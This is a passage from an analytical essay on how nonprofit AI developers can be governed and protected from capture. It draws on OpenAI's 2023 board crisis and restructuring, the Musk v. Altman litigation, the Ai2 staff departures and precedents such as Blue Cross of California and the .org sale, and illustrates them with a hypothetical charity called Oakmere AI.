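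Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to his colleagues, but people disagree about how far it was responsible for what followed. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI to take Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court in May 2026 that he had demanded this, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Both accounts can be true, because offering jobs to a company's entire staff puts pressure on its board even without a demand.

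The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. That seems right, since people threaten to resign more readily when they have another job waiting.

Microsoft's influence over the new board is harder to judge. On 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A court exhibit described in GeekWire's *"Strong, strong no"* lists the candidates. Scott firmly rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined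 the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in 2024.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board even though Smith had called him too risky. Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that OpenAI's board could have ignored the suggestions. The CMA also found that Microsoft's part in choosing the board was not decisive. Even so, a supplier was able to object to candidates for a charity's board over their ties to the supplier's rivals, a concern that has little to do with the charity's purpose.

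Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board that December, and gave it up in July 2024.

### Weiss's case against relying on board seats

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss uses these events to argue that control of capital, computing and knowledge can matter more than votes. He thinks anyone assessing an AI company should ask whose withdrawal would hurt it most. Investors often pay in stages, so their leverage grows as the company runs out of cash. Large technology companies can withhold computing, and a famous founder can threaten to leave.

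Weiss uses a simple example to show why even a board devoted to the public might give in to an investor. A company has one product, whose value to society may be positive or negative. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but reduce profits. The only investor threatens to close the company, an outcome worth 0 to society, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

| Value without the feature | Value with it | What the board would do if free | What it does under the threat | Loss to society |
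|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last case the board gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than none. Only directors who refused all compromise on safety would be immune to this pressure, and Weiss thinks they would do harm by blocking useful products.

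The example assumes that the board believes the threat. An investor that closes a company loses its own money, so a determined board might doubt the threat and refuse to give in. OpenAI's directors had less reason to think the staff were bluffing, because Microsoft had promised the staff jobs. Leverage therefore depends partly on how much the person making a threat would lose by carrying it out.

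Employees who build the technology have a subtler source of power, because they understand it better than outside directors do. Even directors with no financial interest in a launch may miss a danger that the engineers have not mentioned, or block a safe product because they distrust honest advice. Having their own staff would help, but Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at OpenAI's nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire's report of the trial.

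Weiss also doubts that capping investors' profits makes them more careful. In 2023, 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups came from deals that included corporate investors. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11% ranked financial returns above strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap on dividends does not limit what such an investor earns by selling computing or using the technology in its own products. By March 2025, Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its partnership with OpenAI, though it spent heavily to earn it.

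A cap can even lead an investor to oppose a safety feature. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million and a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An investor with an uncapped half share would support the feature, because the expected value of that share would rise from $50 million to $52.5 million. If a cap limited the investor to $50 million, the good outcome would bring no gain and the bad one would still cost $5 million. The expected value would then fall to $47.5 million, giving the investor a financial reason to vote against the feature.

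Finally, Weiss argues that unusual structures deter investors and staff. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes, which a cap on returns rules out. They may also pay less for shares if an outside body can block a sale, and engineers may prefer employers whose shares can rise without limit. Weiss accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic attracted plenty of investors at first because their founders were exceptional, but doubts that a typical start-up could do the same. Anthropic's listing, with a trust electing most of its directors, confirms that an unusual structure can do a famous company little harm, but an unknown developer lacks that advantage.

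### What formal rights were still worth

Weiss concedes that formal control matters, and OpenAI's later history suggests that it matters more than his argument implies. When OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, the attorneys general could object to the loss of a charity's property because the nonprofit had a legal right to manage OpenAI's business. They would have had no such right to defend if OpenAI had been an ordinary company that only promised to be careful.

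As a result, the nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors and received a larger stake than the original plan reportedly offered. It is uncertain whether this made up for losing the profits above the caps, but OpenAI had to pay for something that might be nearly worthless under Weiss's theory.

The caps complicate Weiss's argument. In January 2023 Smith projected a $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, so the investment was hardly purely strategic. Weiss acknowledges that the caps must have mattered to investors if, as the press reported, they pressed for the restructuring that removed the caps.

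Formal rights had some value even in November 2023. Altman needed the old directors' agreement to return, so he gave up his board seat and reluctantly accepted Summers as a director. He rejoined the board in March 2024. A right that people can overcome in five days is a weak safeguard in an emergency. But the restructuring took ten months from the first proposal, which gave public officials and critics time to use the rights the nonprofit still had.

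### The departures from Ai2

Ai2, which has no investors, lost senior staff to Microsoft in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced in March that he was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, said Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that the board had to consider whether this was a good use of charitable money. Microsoft hired Farhadi later that month, along with the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and the researchers Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the team behind OLMo.

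The ten people who left were only about 5% of Ai2's staff, but some of them were very hard to replace. Hajishirzi had helped lead OLMo and the $152 million project. The departures had some of the same causes as OpenAI's crisis. Microsoft could offer far more computing than a nonprofit could, and the researchers' skills were valuable to both Microsoft and Ai2. According to GeekWire's unnamed sources, the change in the Fund for Science and Technology's approach also contributed. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission remained the same.

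There is no public evidence that anyone at Ai2 used the threat of leaving to overturn a decision. OpenAI's employees wanted their chief executive back and had stakes in the company's future profits, so they had reason to fight over who ran it. Ai2's researchers had no such stakes, and those who wanted to build the largest models could go elsewhere. Those who joined Microsoft brought it their expertise but gave it no influence over Ai2's board.

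A nonprofit without investors can avoid a staff revolt over profits and still lose the people it needs for its most ambitious work. Over time, this could change its purpose in practice if it took on only projects that its funders liked and its remaining staff could manage. That has not clearly happened at Ai2. Clark, its interim chief executive, still listed open models among its priorities in May, and on 30 November Ai2 announced a week of fully open releases, including tools for training models.

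### Terms that limit leverage

A developer with several suppliers is less vulnerable if one threatens to withdraw. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing, so OpenAI could buy some elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. OpenAI had also found new investors. The CMA thought these changes had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, though Microsoft still had considerable influence. A smaller developer can seek the same freedom from the start by refusing exclusive contracts, requiring long notice before a supplier withdraws, and keeping its software able to run on other companies' machines, but it may have to give up a discount.

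Reserves give a developer time to find another funder. Suppose one foundation gives Oakmere £24 million a year and Oakmere would need 18 months to replace it. Oakmere would need £36 million in reserve to carry on unchanged if the foundation left. If four funders gave £6 million each, Oakmere would need only £9 million to cover the loss of any one. That assumes the others stay, but Weiss notes that when an existing investor refuses to invest more, others take it as a warning, and donors might react similarly.

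A gift agreement should not let the donor veto research, appointments or publications. Oakmere could accept money for a particular project within its objects and report on how it spent the money, while keeping all other decisions for its board. It should also ask for a binding commitment to several years of funding, because a donor who can stop paying at any time has something close to a veto. Small nonprofits may not be able to insist on this, but they can at least refuse to let a single donor pay for their most important safety work.

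Publication rights protect the work itself. Ai2 publishes its models with their training data and code, so when the core of the OLMo team left for Microsoft, everyone else could still use and study what the team had released. Oakmere's contracts should let it publish its results without a funder's or supplier's permission, including results that embarrass them. The contracts should not require publication, so that Oakmere can withhold dangerous findings.

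Staff are the hardest group to protect against, because no contract can make researchers stay permanently. Oakmere can make sure several people understand each important system and avoid giving employees stakes in a subsidiary's profits. Before dismissing a chief executive, it can also ask which staff would leave too and who has offered to hire them.

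## How assets leave a nonprofit

Oakmere AI's articles bar it from paying dividends to its members, but it still has to hire researchers, buy computers and sell access to its models. Any of these deals can enrich an insider if Oakmere pays too much or charges too little, and its accounts would show an ordinary expense or sale, not a dividend.

Under British and American law, a nonprofit that transfers assets should get fair value, roughly the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both knew the facts and neither had to trade. If the other party is an insider, the terms should be at arm's length, meaning no worse for the nonprofit than a stranger would offer. Directors who stand to gain should leave the decision to those who don't. How strictly these rules apply depends on the country and the legal form. The UK's asset lock on community interest companies, for example,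 permits any transfer at full market value, so it protects a company's wealth only if someone can work out that value.

### Why an AI developer is hard to price

AI developers are harder to value than office buildings, which a valuer can price from sales of similar buildings nearby. AI developers rarely change hands, and their value changes quickly. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, OpenAI's value rose from roughly $86 billion in early 2024 to a reported $1.25 trillion in November 2026. An owner who sold at the first price received about 7% of what the same fraction of the company would fetch less than three years later. A nonprofit's directors could approve such a sale honestly, on good advice, and still give up most of the asset's later value. If they refused to sell, the company could fail.

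A model loses much of its value when a better one appears. Researchers are not property, so a competitor can hire them away, as Microsoft did with several from Ai2. The right to control a company's future systems may be worth more than its current models and staff combined, but nobody trades that right separately, so it has no market price.

### Selling the shares and giving away the control

Suppose Oakmere owns 30% of its trading company, along with a special share that lets it appoint the board, and investors own the other 70%. The company has 100 million ordinary shares, which sell for £100 each, so the company is worth £10 billion and Oakmere's ordinary shares are worth £3 billion. The investors offer £3 billion for everything Oakmere holds, including the special share. An independent valuer confirms the £100 price and none of Oakmere's directors has a conflict of interest, so the sale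 appears to pass every test.

But the £100 share price reflects the board's power to delay a launch for safety. Suppose the shares would be worth £140 each without Oakmere's control. The investors, who already held £7 billion in shares, bought Oakmere's shares for £3 billion in cash and now own a company worth £14 billion, so they are £4 billion better off. Oakmere received only the £3 billion its ordinary shares were already worth, and nothing for the special share, although giving that up created the whole gain.

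Oakmere could have asked for much more. The investors would have broken even at £7 billion, and an equal split of the gain would have given Oakmere £5 billion. If the extra profit came from skipping tests that protect people outside the company, even £7 billion might be too little, and Oakmere's purpose might require it to refuse to sell at any price.

Oakmere may use its control only for its mission, so a valuer could correctly object that the control has no cash value to Oakmere. But it has a cash value to the investors, and a seller normally bargains over what the buyer will gain. A better objection is that the share price may already include a bet that Oakmere will sell. If everyone expected the sale, the shares might already trade at £140, and Oakmere would collect £4.2 billion. Even then, it would get only 30% of a gain that depended entirely on its consent.

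The Center for AI Safety described OpenAI's plan of December 2024 as a sale of the nonprofit's controlling shares to the for-profit side of the company. A valuation of those shares alone would have left out the nonprofit's right to manage the business, its right to profits above the caps and its claim on artificial general intelligence. Not For Private Gain pointed to another loss, which valuers would not normally price. The attorneys general could supervise OpenAI's business only through the nonprofit's board, so they would also lose any power the board gave up.

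### Musk's offer of $97.4 billion

In February 2025, while that plan was still pending, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash. In their letter, they set a deadline of 10 May and asked for access to the company's facilities, books and records (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Altman refused on social media before the letter became public.

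Whether the offer was generous depends on what Musk was trying to buy. Mathews describes a bid for OpenAI's operating assets, while Fortune (2025) describes a bid for the nonprofit's assets. Press reports had valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, so the offer was generous if it was for that stake alone, at more than three times the reported value. But the same reports implied that the whole business was worth roughly $160 billion to $330 billion, so the offer was low if it was for everything.

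Musk was also an unusual bidder because he owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. He might have offered extra to remove a rival, or expected a refusal and bid to make the restructuring more expensive. NDTV Profit reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later accused him of repeatedly trying to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain". The bidders also wanted to inspect the books, and might have lowered the price afterwards. The offer is therefore weak evidence of an exact value, but better evidence that somebody would pay for control as well as for a share of the profits. The $30 billion figure may not have included the value of control.

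OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to accept the highest bid, because a charity whose purpose is safe AI may refuse any buyer it does not trust with the technology. That defence is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan at the time, under which the nonprofit would have given up control anyway, reportedly for much less than Musk was offering. OpenAI could answer that the plan left the business with managers who already shared the mission, but its directors would then have had to believe that those managers would keep to the mission without the nonprofit's supervision.

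Musk's bid for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI may have helped the nonprofit. *Not For Private Gain* cites a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help fend off an unwanted takeover. By October 2025, eight months after the bid, Microsoft's stake of about 27%, which carried no comparable control, was worth $135 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. At that valuation, selling the nonprofit's interest at Musk's price would have been a financial mistake.

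### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its private insurance business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares to the public. The sale brought Blue Cross $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. California required a nonprofit that converted into a for-profit business to give the full value of its assets to charity. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing because it had not fully converted.

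State regulators at first approved the move without requiring any charitable payment. After they changed their minds, Blue Cross said it would donate more than $100 million over 20 years, or a little over $5 million a year. *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by the American health advocacy group Community Catalyst, records that the Commissioner of Corporations rejected a figure of $100 million and hired independent consultants to value the company. In September 1995 the Commissioner, Gary Mendoza, approved a plan for charities worth $3.2 billion that would give away at least $160 million a year.

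Mendoza had considerable leverage because WellPoint also needed approval for a merger, as the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK* (1995) reports. Consumer groups and legislators had kept up the pressure for two years. WellPoint's stock market listing must have helped too, since anyone could estimate the value of Blue Cross's 80% stake from the share price.

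The final sum was slightly smaller, with a combined endowment of about $3 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). The Los Angeles Business Journal reports that the California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion. The total was still about 30 times the offer the Commissioner had rejected. The California Endowment now has more than $3 billion in assets.

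The case shows why a regulator should look at where the business has gone, even if the nonprofit at the top keeps its name and legal form. But the settlement protected only the money, not the nonprofit's control. Californians received two large health charities, while the insurer became an ordinary company run for its shareholders. That may have been a reasonable exchange for health insurance. But if a nonprofit exists to keep dangerous technology out of careless hands, a larger grant budget cannot make up for losing control of that technology.

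Competing bids can help a nonprofit find out what its business is worth, unless its directors discourage them. In 1999, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado arranged to join Anthem, a for-profit insurer. Their loan agreement required the nonprofit to pay Anthem $6 million if it withdrew, plus half of any extra money it obtained by accepting a higher bid. WellPoint then offered $266 million, $111 million more than Anthem. Accepting would have required paying Anthem about $61 million, plus any increase in interest on the loan. Community Catalyst reports that WellPoint withdrew after the nonprofit failed to say whether it would enforce these terms. Another bidder later appeared, and even this badly weakened competition raised the price. Anthem eventually put $155 million into a charitable foundation, $55 million more than it had first promised.

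### The sale of .org

The Internet Society, an American nonprofit, owned Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that runs the register of internet addresses ending in .org. In November 2019 it agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion, according to *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020). PIR contributed about $48 million to the Internet Society in 2018, so the sale would have brought in more than 20 years of such payments at once.

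Critics objected that PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help finance its own purchase. Charities with .org addresses feared higher prices, censorship and misuse of their data. Few critics could complain that the Internet Society was selling PIR for too little.

ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, blocked the sale of PIR to Ethos on 30 April 2020. Its contracts with PIR required its consent to a change of control, which it could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explains that the debt would benefit the Internet Society, Ethos and the other investors, but not PIR or its users. Ethos said it planned to hold PIR for ten years, but made no enforceable promise about how long it would stay. It also said it had no current plans to pay out PIR's spare cash, but ICANN feared that payouts might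 drain the company.

Ethos and PIR had offered limits on price increases and a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to policies on free expression and users' data. ICANN was unconvinced because PIR's board would have to approve the council's members, which might let the owners capture the council.

California's attorney general had urged ICANN to refuse consent. He had authority over ICANN because it is a California nonprofit. PIR was incorporated in Pennsylvania, where the attorney general and a court had yet to decide on its conversion. ICANN allowed PIR to apply again if the court approved. Ethos called the refusal a dangerous precedent. Its objection had some merit, because a third party had blocked the deal on broad public-interest grounds after the buyer and seller had agreed on a price. But PIR had accepted the clause requiring ICANN's consent when it signed the contracts.

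An AI developer could use the same device. If Oakmere licensed a valuable dataset from a university, the contract could end the licence if Oakmere came under new control without the university's consent. Unlike a clause in Oakmere's articles, this one could not be removed even by a unanimous vote of its members, because changing the contract would require the university's agreement. But the clause would protect only what the university supplied, and a rich bidder might manage without the dataset.

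### Exclusive licences

A nonprofit can give up most of an asset's value while still owning it. Suppose Oakmere gives one company the sole right to use its best model for five years, in return for 5% of the model's sales. If a better model will replace it in three years, the company has effectively bought the original, even though a rule in Oakmere's articles against selling its models might not apply.

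An insider should pay the same royalty for a licence as a stranger would. But if the company gives the model away to attract customers to its cloud business, a 5% royalty on sales of the model earns Oakmere nothing, even if 5% is a fair rate. Oakmere could insist on a minimum annual payment, keep the right to use the model in its own research, and exclude later models from the licence.

Local News Matters (2026) reports that in 2023 OpenAI's board approved a contract in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and obtained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Elon Musk argued in his lawsuit that this contract was a key part of a breach of charitable trust. A jury later rejected the suit because he had filed it too late. Shivon Zilis, a director who has four children with Musk, had voted for the contract. It is hard to say whether $10 billion was a fair price for the rights,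 because it also bought Microsoft a share of future profits, and nobody priced the two separately.

### Spin-off companies

When a research institute lacks the money or the wish to sell something it invented, its staff may leave to start a company that will sell it. This happened at the French nonprofit Kyutai, which describes Gradium as its first spin-off and says the company will turn Kyutai's open speech research into products.

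Sifted's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt backs voice AI startup Gradium* (2025) reports that Gradium raised $70 million by selling shares in a round led by outside investment firms FirstMark and Eurazeo. Xavier Niel, Rodolphe Saadé and Eric Schmidt, who had backed Kyutai with €300 million, also bought shares. A donor cannot take a dividend from Kyutai but can profit from a company that builds on its research.

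This need not be improper. Kyutai publishes its research, so Gradium's competitors can build on it too, and the public may get better products sooner. If the donors paid the same price as the outside firms, they got no special discount. But outside investors negotiate a low price for themselves, not a good deal for the nonprofit, and they benefit if the research comes free.

Kyutai's fair share of Gradium would depend on what it gave the company besides published work, such as unpublished code, patents or its employees' time. If Oakmere contributed such things to a new company worth £200 million, a 10% stake would be worth £20 million, and directors with no shares in the company should negotiate it. The test is most likely to fail when the nonprofit's research director also founded the company, since nobody else may understand what the nonprofit is giving up. The prospect of a spin-off can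 also influence research, because scientists who hope to start a company may choose projects that will sell, or delay publishing their best results until they have left.

### Pay

In the United States, a charity's board can usually defend an executive's pay if members with no conflict of interest approved it, compared it with pay for similar work elsewhere and recorded their reasons. But an AI charity may compare its pay with that of some of the highest-paying companies in the world, and each developer can then justify an increase by pointing to the others.

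Payment in a subsidiary's shares is even harder to judge. Suppose Oakmere's trading company is worth £100 million and gives an engineer 1% of its shares. The directors have approved a payment worth £1 million, which may be reasonable. If the company is later worth £10 billion, the engineer's shares are worth £100 million, less any dilution from new share issues.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed in court in May 2026 that his stake in the business was worth nearly $30 billion (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*), about 230 times what donors gave the nonprofit in total. He said he had not invested any of his own money (WTOP, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). The stake did not break the ban on dividends because it is in the business, not the nonprofit. Brockman helped build the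 company from the start, and its shares might have become worthless. Even so, a founder of a nonprofit became one of the world's richest people through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled.

Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI and had a salary of $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). This removes one conflict of interest, but he has another because much of his wealth is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

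### Contracts with insiders' other companies

A court exhibit listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that his holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Critics allege self-dealing, but Altman denies it and says he withdrew from the key decisions. The table shows three of these companies and Sierra, which Taylor runs.

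| Company | Insider's interest | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion, nuclear fusion | Altman owns about a third, worth about $1.7 billion; Brockman also has a stake | A 2024 agreement on future electricity, and another in March 2026 |
| Cerebras, AI chips | Altman's stake is worth $3.2 million; Brockman has also owned shares | A computing contract worth $20 billion |
| Reddit, social media | Altman's stake was worth over $600 million in 2024; he had sold it by the end of 2025 | A $200 million data deal in 2024 |
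| Sierra, customer-service AI | Taylor is co-founder and chief executive | Customer of OpenAI |

Helion is the largest of Altman's interests on the list. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and vouched for the deal. He also said he was recused on both sides from the 2024 agreement and did not sign it. When asked what recusal meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reports. OpenAI had never bought power from Helion. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed a larger deal. POWER's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy* says that deal could supply up to 5 gigawatts by 2030.

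Recusal from the final decision is useful, but an executive can still choose what the other directors consider. If Oakmere's chief executive recommends one power company and the board finds its price acceptable, the directors may never learn that another would have charged less. Altman's practical answer is that finding energy and computing takes up much of his job, so he could hardly avoid companies he knew well. But that also makes his investments in energy and chips more awkward.

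A letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), which is investigating how OpenAI handles conflicts, cites press reports that Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. OpenAI would have bought about 1.4% of the company, and Altman's stake would have risen on paper from under $2 billion to more than $10 billion. He was formally recused from the decision, but the proposal reportedly unnerved some employees. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Helion was valued at $15.5 billion, less than half the proposed figure, and was hedging on its timetable. Private valuations are rough, and OpenAI might have had good reasons to want a fusion supplier. But a large buyer can enrich an insider by setting a high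 price for the company's shares, even if it pays the insider nothing.

Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras seems too small to explain the size of OpenAI's contract with the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the contract at more than $10 billion in January, and Cerebras's stock market filing in April put it at $20 billion. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed to lend Cerebras $1 billion and may receive about 10% of its shares, so some of the value could flow back to OpenAI. Brockman's stake is harder to dismiss, because he held Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that another director, Adam D'Angelo, also had a personal stake.

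Altman took part in the negotiations with Reddit, and others were in the room with him. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to help because he knew the background, and that any final terms would go to the board for approval. This kind of process can protect a company from an obviously bad deal, but directors who see only the final terms cannot easily tell whether a negotiator with no shares in Reddit would have got better ones.

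Sierra buys from OpenAI, so the risk is that OpenAI might charge it too little or give it early access to new models. In *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024), Taylor said that Sierra also used other suppliers and did not compete directly with OpenAI, and that he would step aside "whenever there is a potential for overlap". OpenAI's sales staff would still know that the customer's boss chaired their board. Reid Hoffman, an investor in other AI companies, took the stricter course in 2023 by leaving OpenAI's board to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

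Whether recusal works also depends on who makes the decision instead. The House Oversight Committee notes that Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund as well as shares in two companies that Altman backed. If Altman recused himself from a decision and Brockman took over, the decision would still be made by an executive with a financial interest in it.

Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation have a financial reason to object if OpenAI overpays a supplier. If it overpaid by $100 million, the Foundation, with about 26% of the shares, would bear roughly $26 million of the loss and the other shareholders would bear the rest. A nonprofit without investors would bear the whole loss, and nobody overseeing it would have lost their own money. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board made an audit committee responsible for reviewing directors' and officers' conflicts of interest,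 but OpenAI has not published the details, according to press reports cited by the House committee. Outsiders could judge the contracts better if they knew which competing offers the audit committee saw, and whether it saw them before an executive with a conflict of interest had chosen a supplier.

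## Who can enforce a nonprofit's commitments

Oakmere AI has no shareholders who could sue on its behalf if its directors overpaid an insider or abandoned its purpose. The people its research was meant to help would bear the loss, but they might never hear about it. Someone else needs the legal right to sue, called standing, and a reason to use it.

### Who can act, and on what ground

The details vary between countries and legal forms, but five groups can usually do something.

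| Who | Ground for acting | What they can obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director | Colleagues have broken their duties | A court order, or repayment | Has to sue people they work with |
| Members | The board has broken the articles or lost their confidence | A court order, or a new board | Many nonprofits have no members besides the directors |
| Attorney general or charity regulator | Directors have misused charitable assets or abandoned the purpose | A block on a deal, repayment, new directors or a settlement | Has many other charities to watch |
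| Tax authority | Insiders have benefited improperly | Taxes on the insiders, or an end to the tax exemption | Ending the exemption hurts the charity itself |
| A donor | The nonprofit has broken the conditions of a gift | An order to keep to the conditions | Has to prove the conditions existed, and sue in time |

Directors and members know the most about the nonprofit, but they can't be relied on to enforce its commitments once a commercial partner has won them over. A tax authority can punish insiders who overpay themselves, but it can do little about a board that draws modest salaries and neglects the mission. The main outside enforcers are therefore other public officials and donors.

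Officials have the widest powers but too few resources to watch every nonprofit closely. Few nonprofits will get as much attention as OpenAI, whose restructuring Delaware's attorney general reviewed with help from outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis.

Members of the public can only ask an official to act. In April 2025, more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). OpenAI replied that it was "doubling down" on the nonprofit's work, not selling it. A month later, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits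 this change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The petitioners may have helped by showing the attorneys general that the public cared.

### When a donor can sue

A person who gives Oakmere £5 million normally gives it up permanently. Under the older American rule, donors could not sue to enforce a charitable trust (a legal duty to use property for a charitable purpose), even one they had created themselves. California law has since moved in donors' favour. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, only the attorney general could enforce such a trust there until 1964. That year the state's supreme court let a charity's trustees sue too, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official.

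In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery on condition that it supported basic research, and accused UCLA of failing to appoint anyone qualified. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no separate trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, can. If a donor gives Oakmere £5 million "for its work", the directors may spend it on anything within Oakmere's objects. If the donor gives the money for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, the donor has a specific purpose to enforce.

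Gonzalez Rogers made this ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Musk had given about $38 million, much of it through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any right to sue by donating this way. The judge disagreed, because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. The opposite rule would have left many American gifts without a donor able to enforce their terms.

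OpenAI also argued that a California law on standing did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation. The judge rejected this too, since OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and worked mainly there. A founder therefore cannot count on avoiding one state's charity law by incorporating in another. But the ruling is one trial judge's reading of California law, and courts elsewhere may be less willing to grant donors standing.

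### What Musk claimed

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. OpenAI answered that the gifts were ordinary donations for its general purposes.

No formal gift agreement settled the matter, so both sides relied on old emails and notes. In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop paying unless they committed themselves to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it. Two months later Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not claim to be committed, because if they became a for-profit within three months "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk's own record was mixed because he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his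 car company, as a source of cash.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. But she wrote that if they had, the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk, according to Fortune (2025). A signed document setting out the conditions of his gifts might have changed the outcome.

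By January 2026 the judge had found enough evidence to send the main claims to trial, including one that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. When Kevin Scott of Microsoft heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, he wondered in an email whether its big donors knew of them. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness should be returned) and the claim against Microsoft.

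Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and direct about $150 billion to charity. His expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value, more than 3,500 times what Musk gave, to Musk's donations. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, which had generated enormous value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

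### Why he lost

The result of the three-week trial in Oakland depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A limitation period sets a deadline for suing, which stops people from reviving old disputes after memories have faded and others have relied on the new arrangements. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. The period could begin late if he had no reason to know of the breach when it happened, so the jury had to decide what he knew, or should have known, before August 2021.

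| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that his co-founders are deceiving him, and stops his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company |
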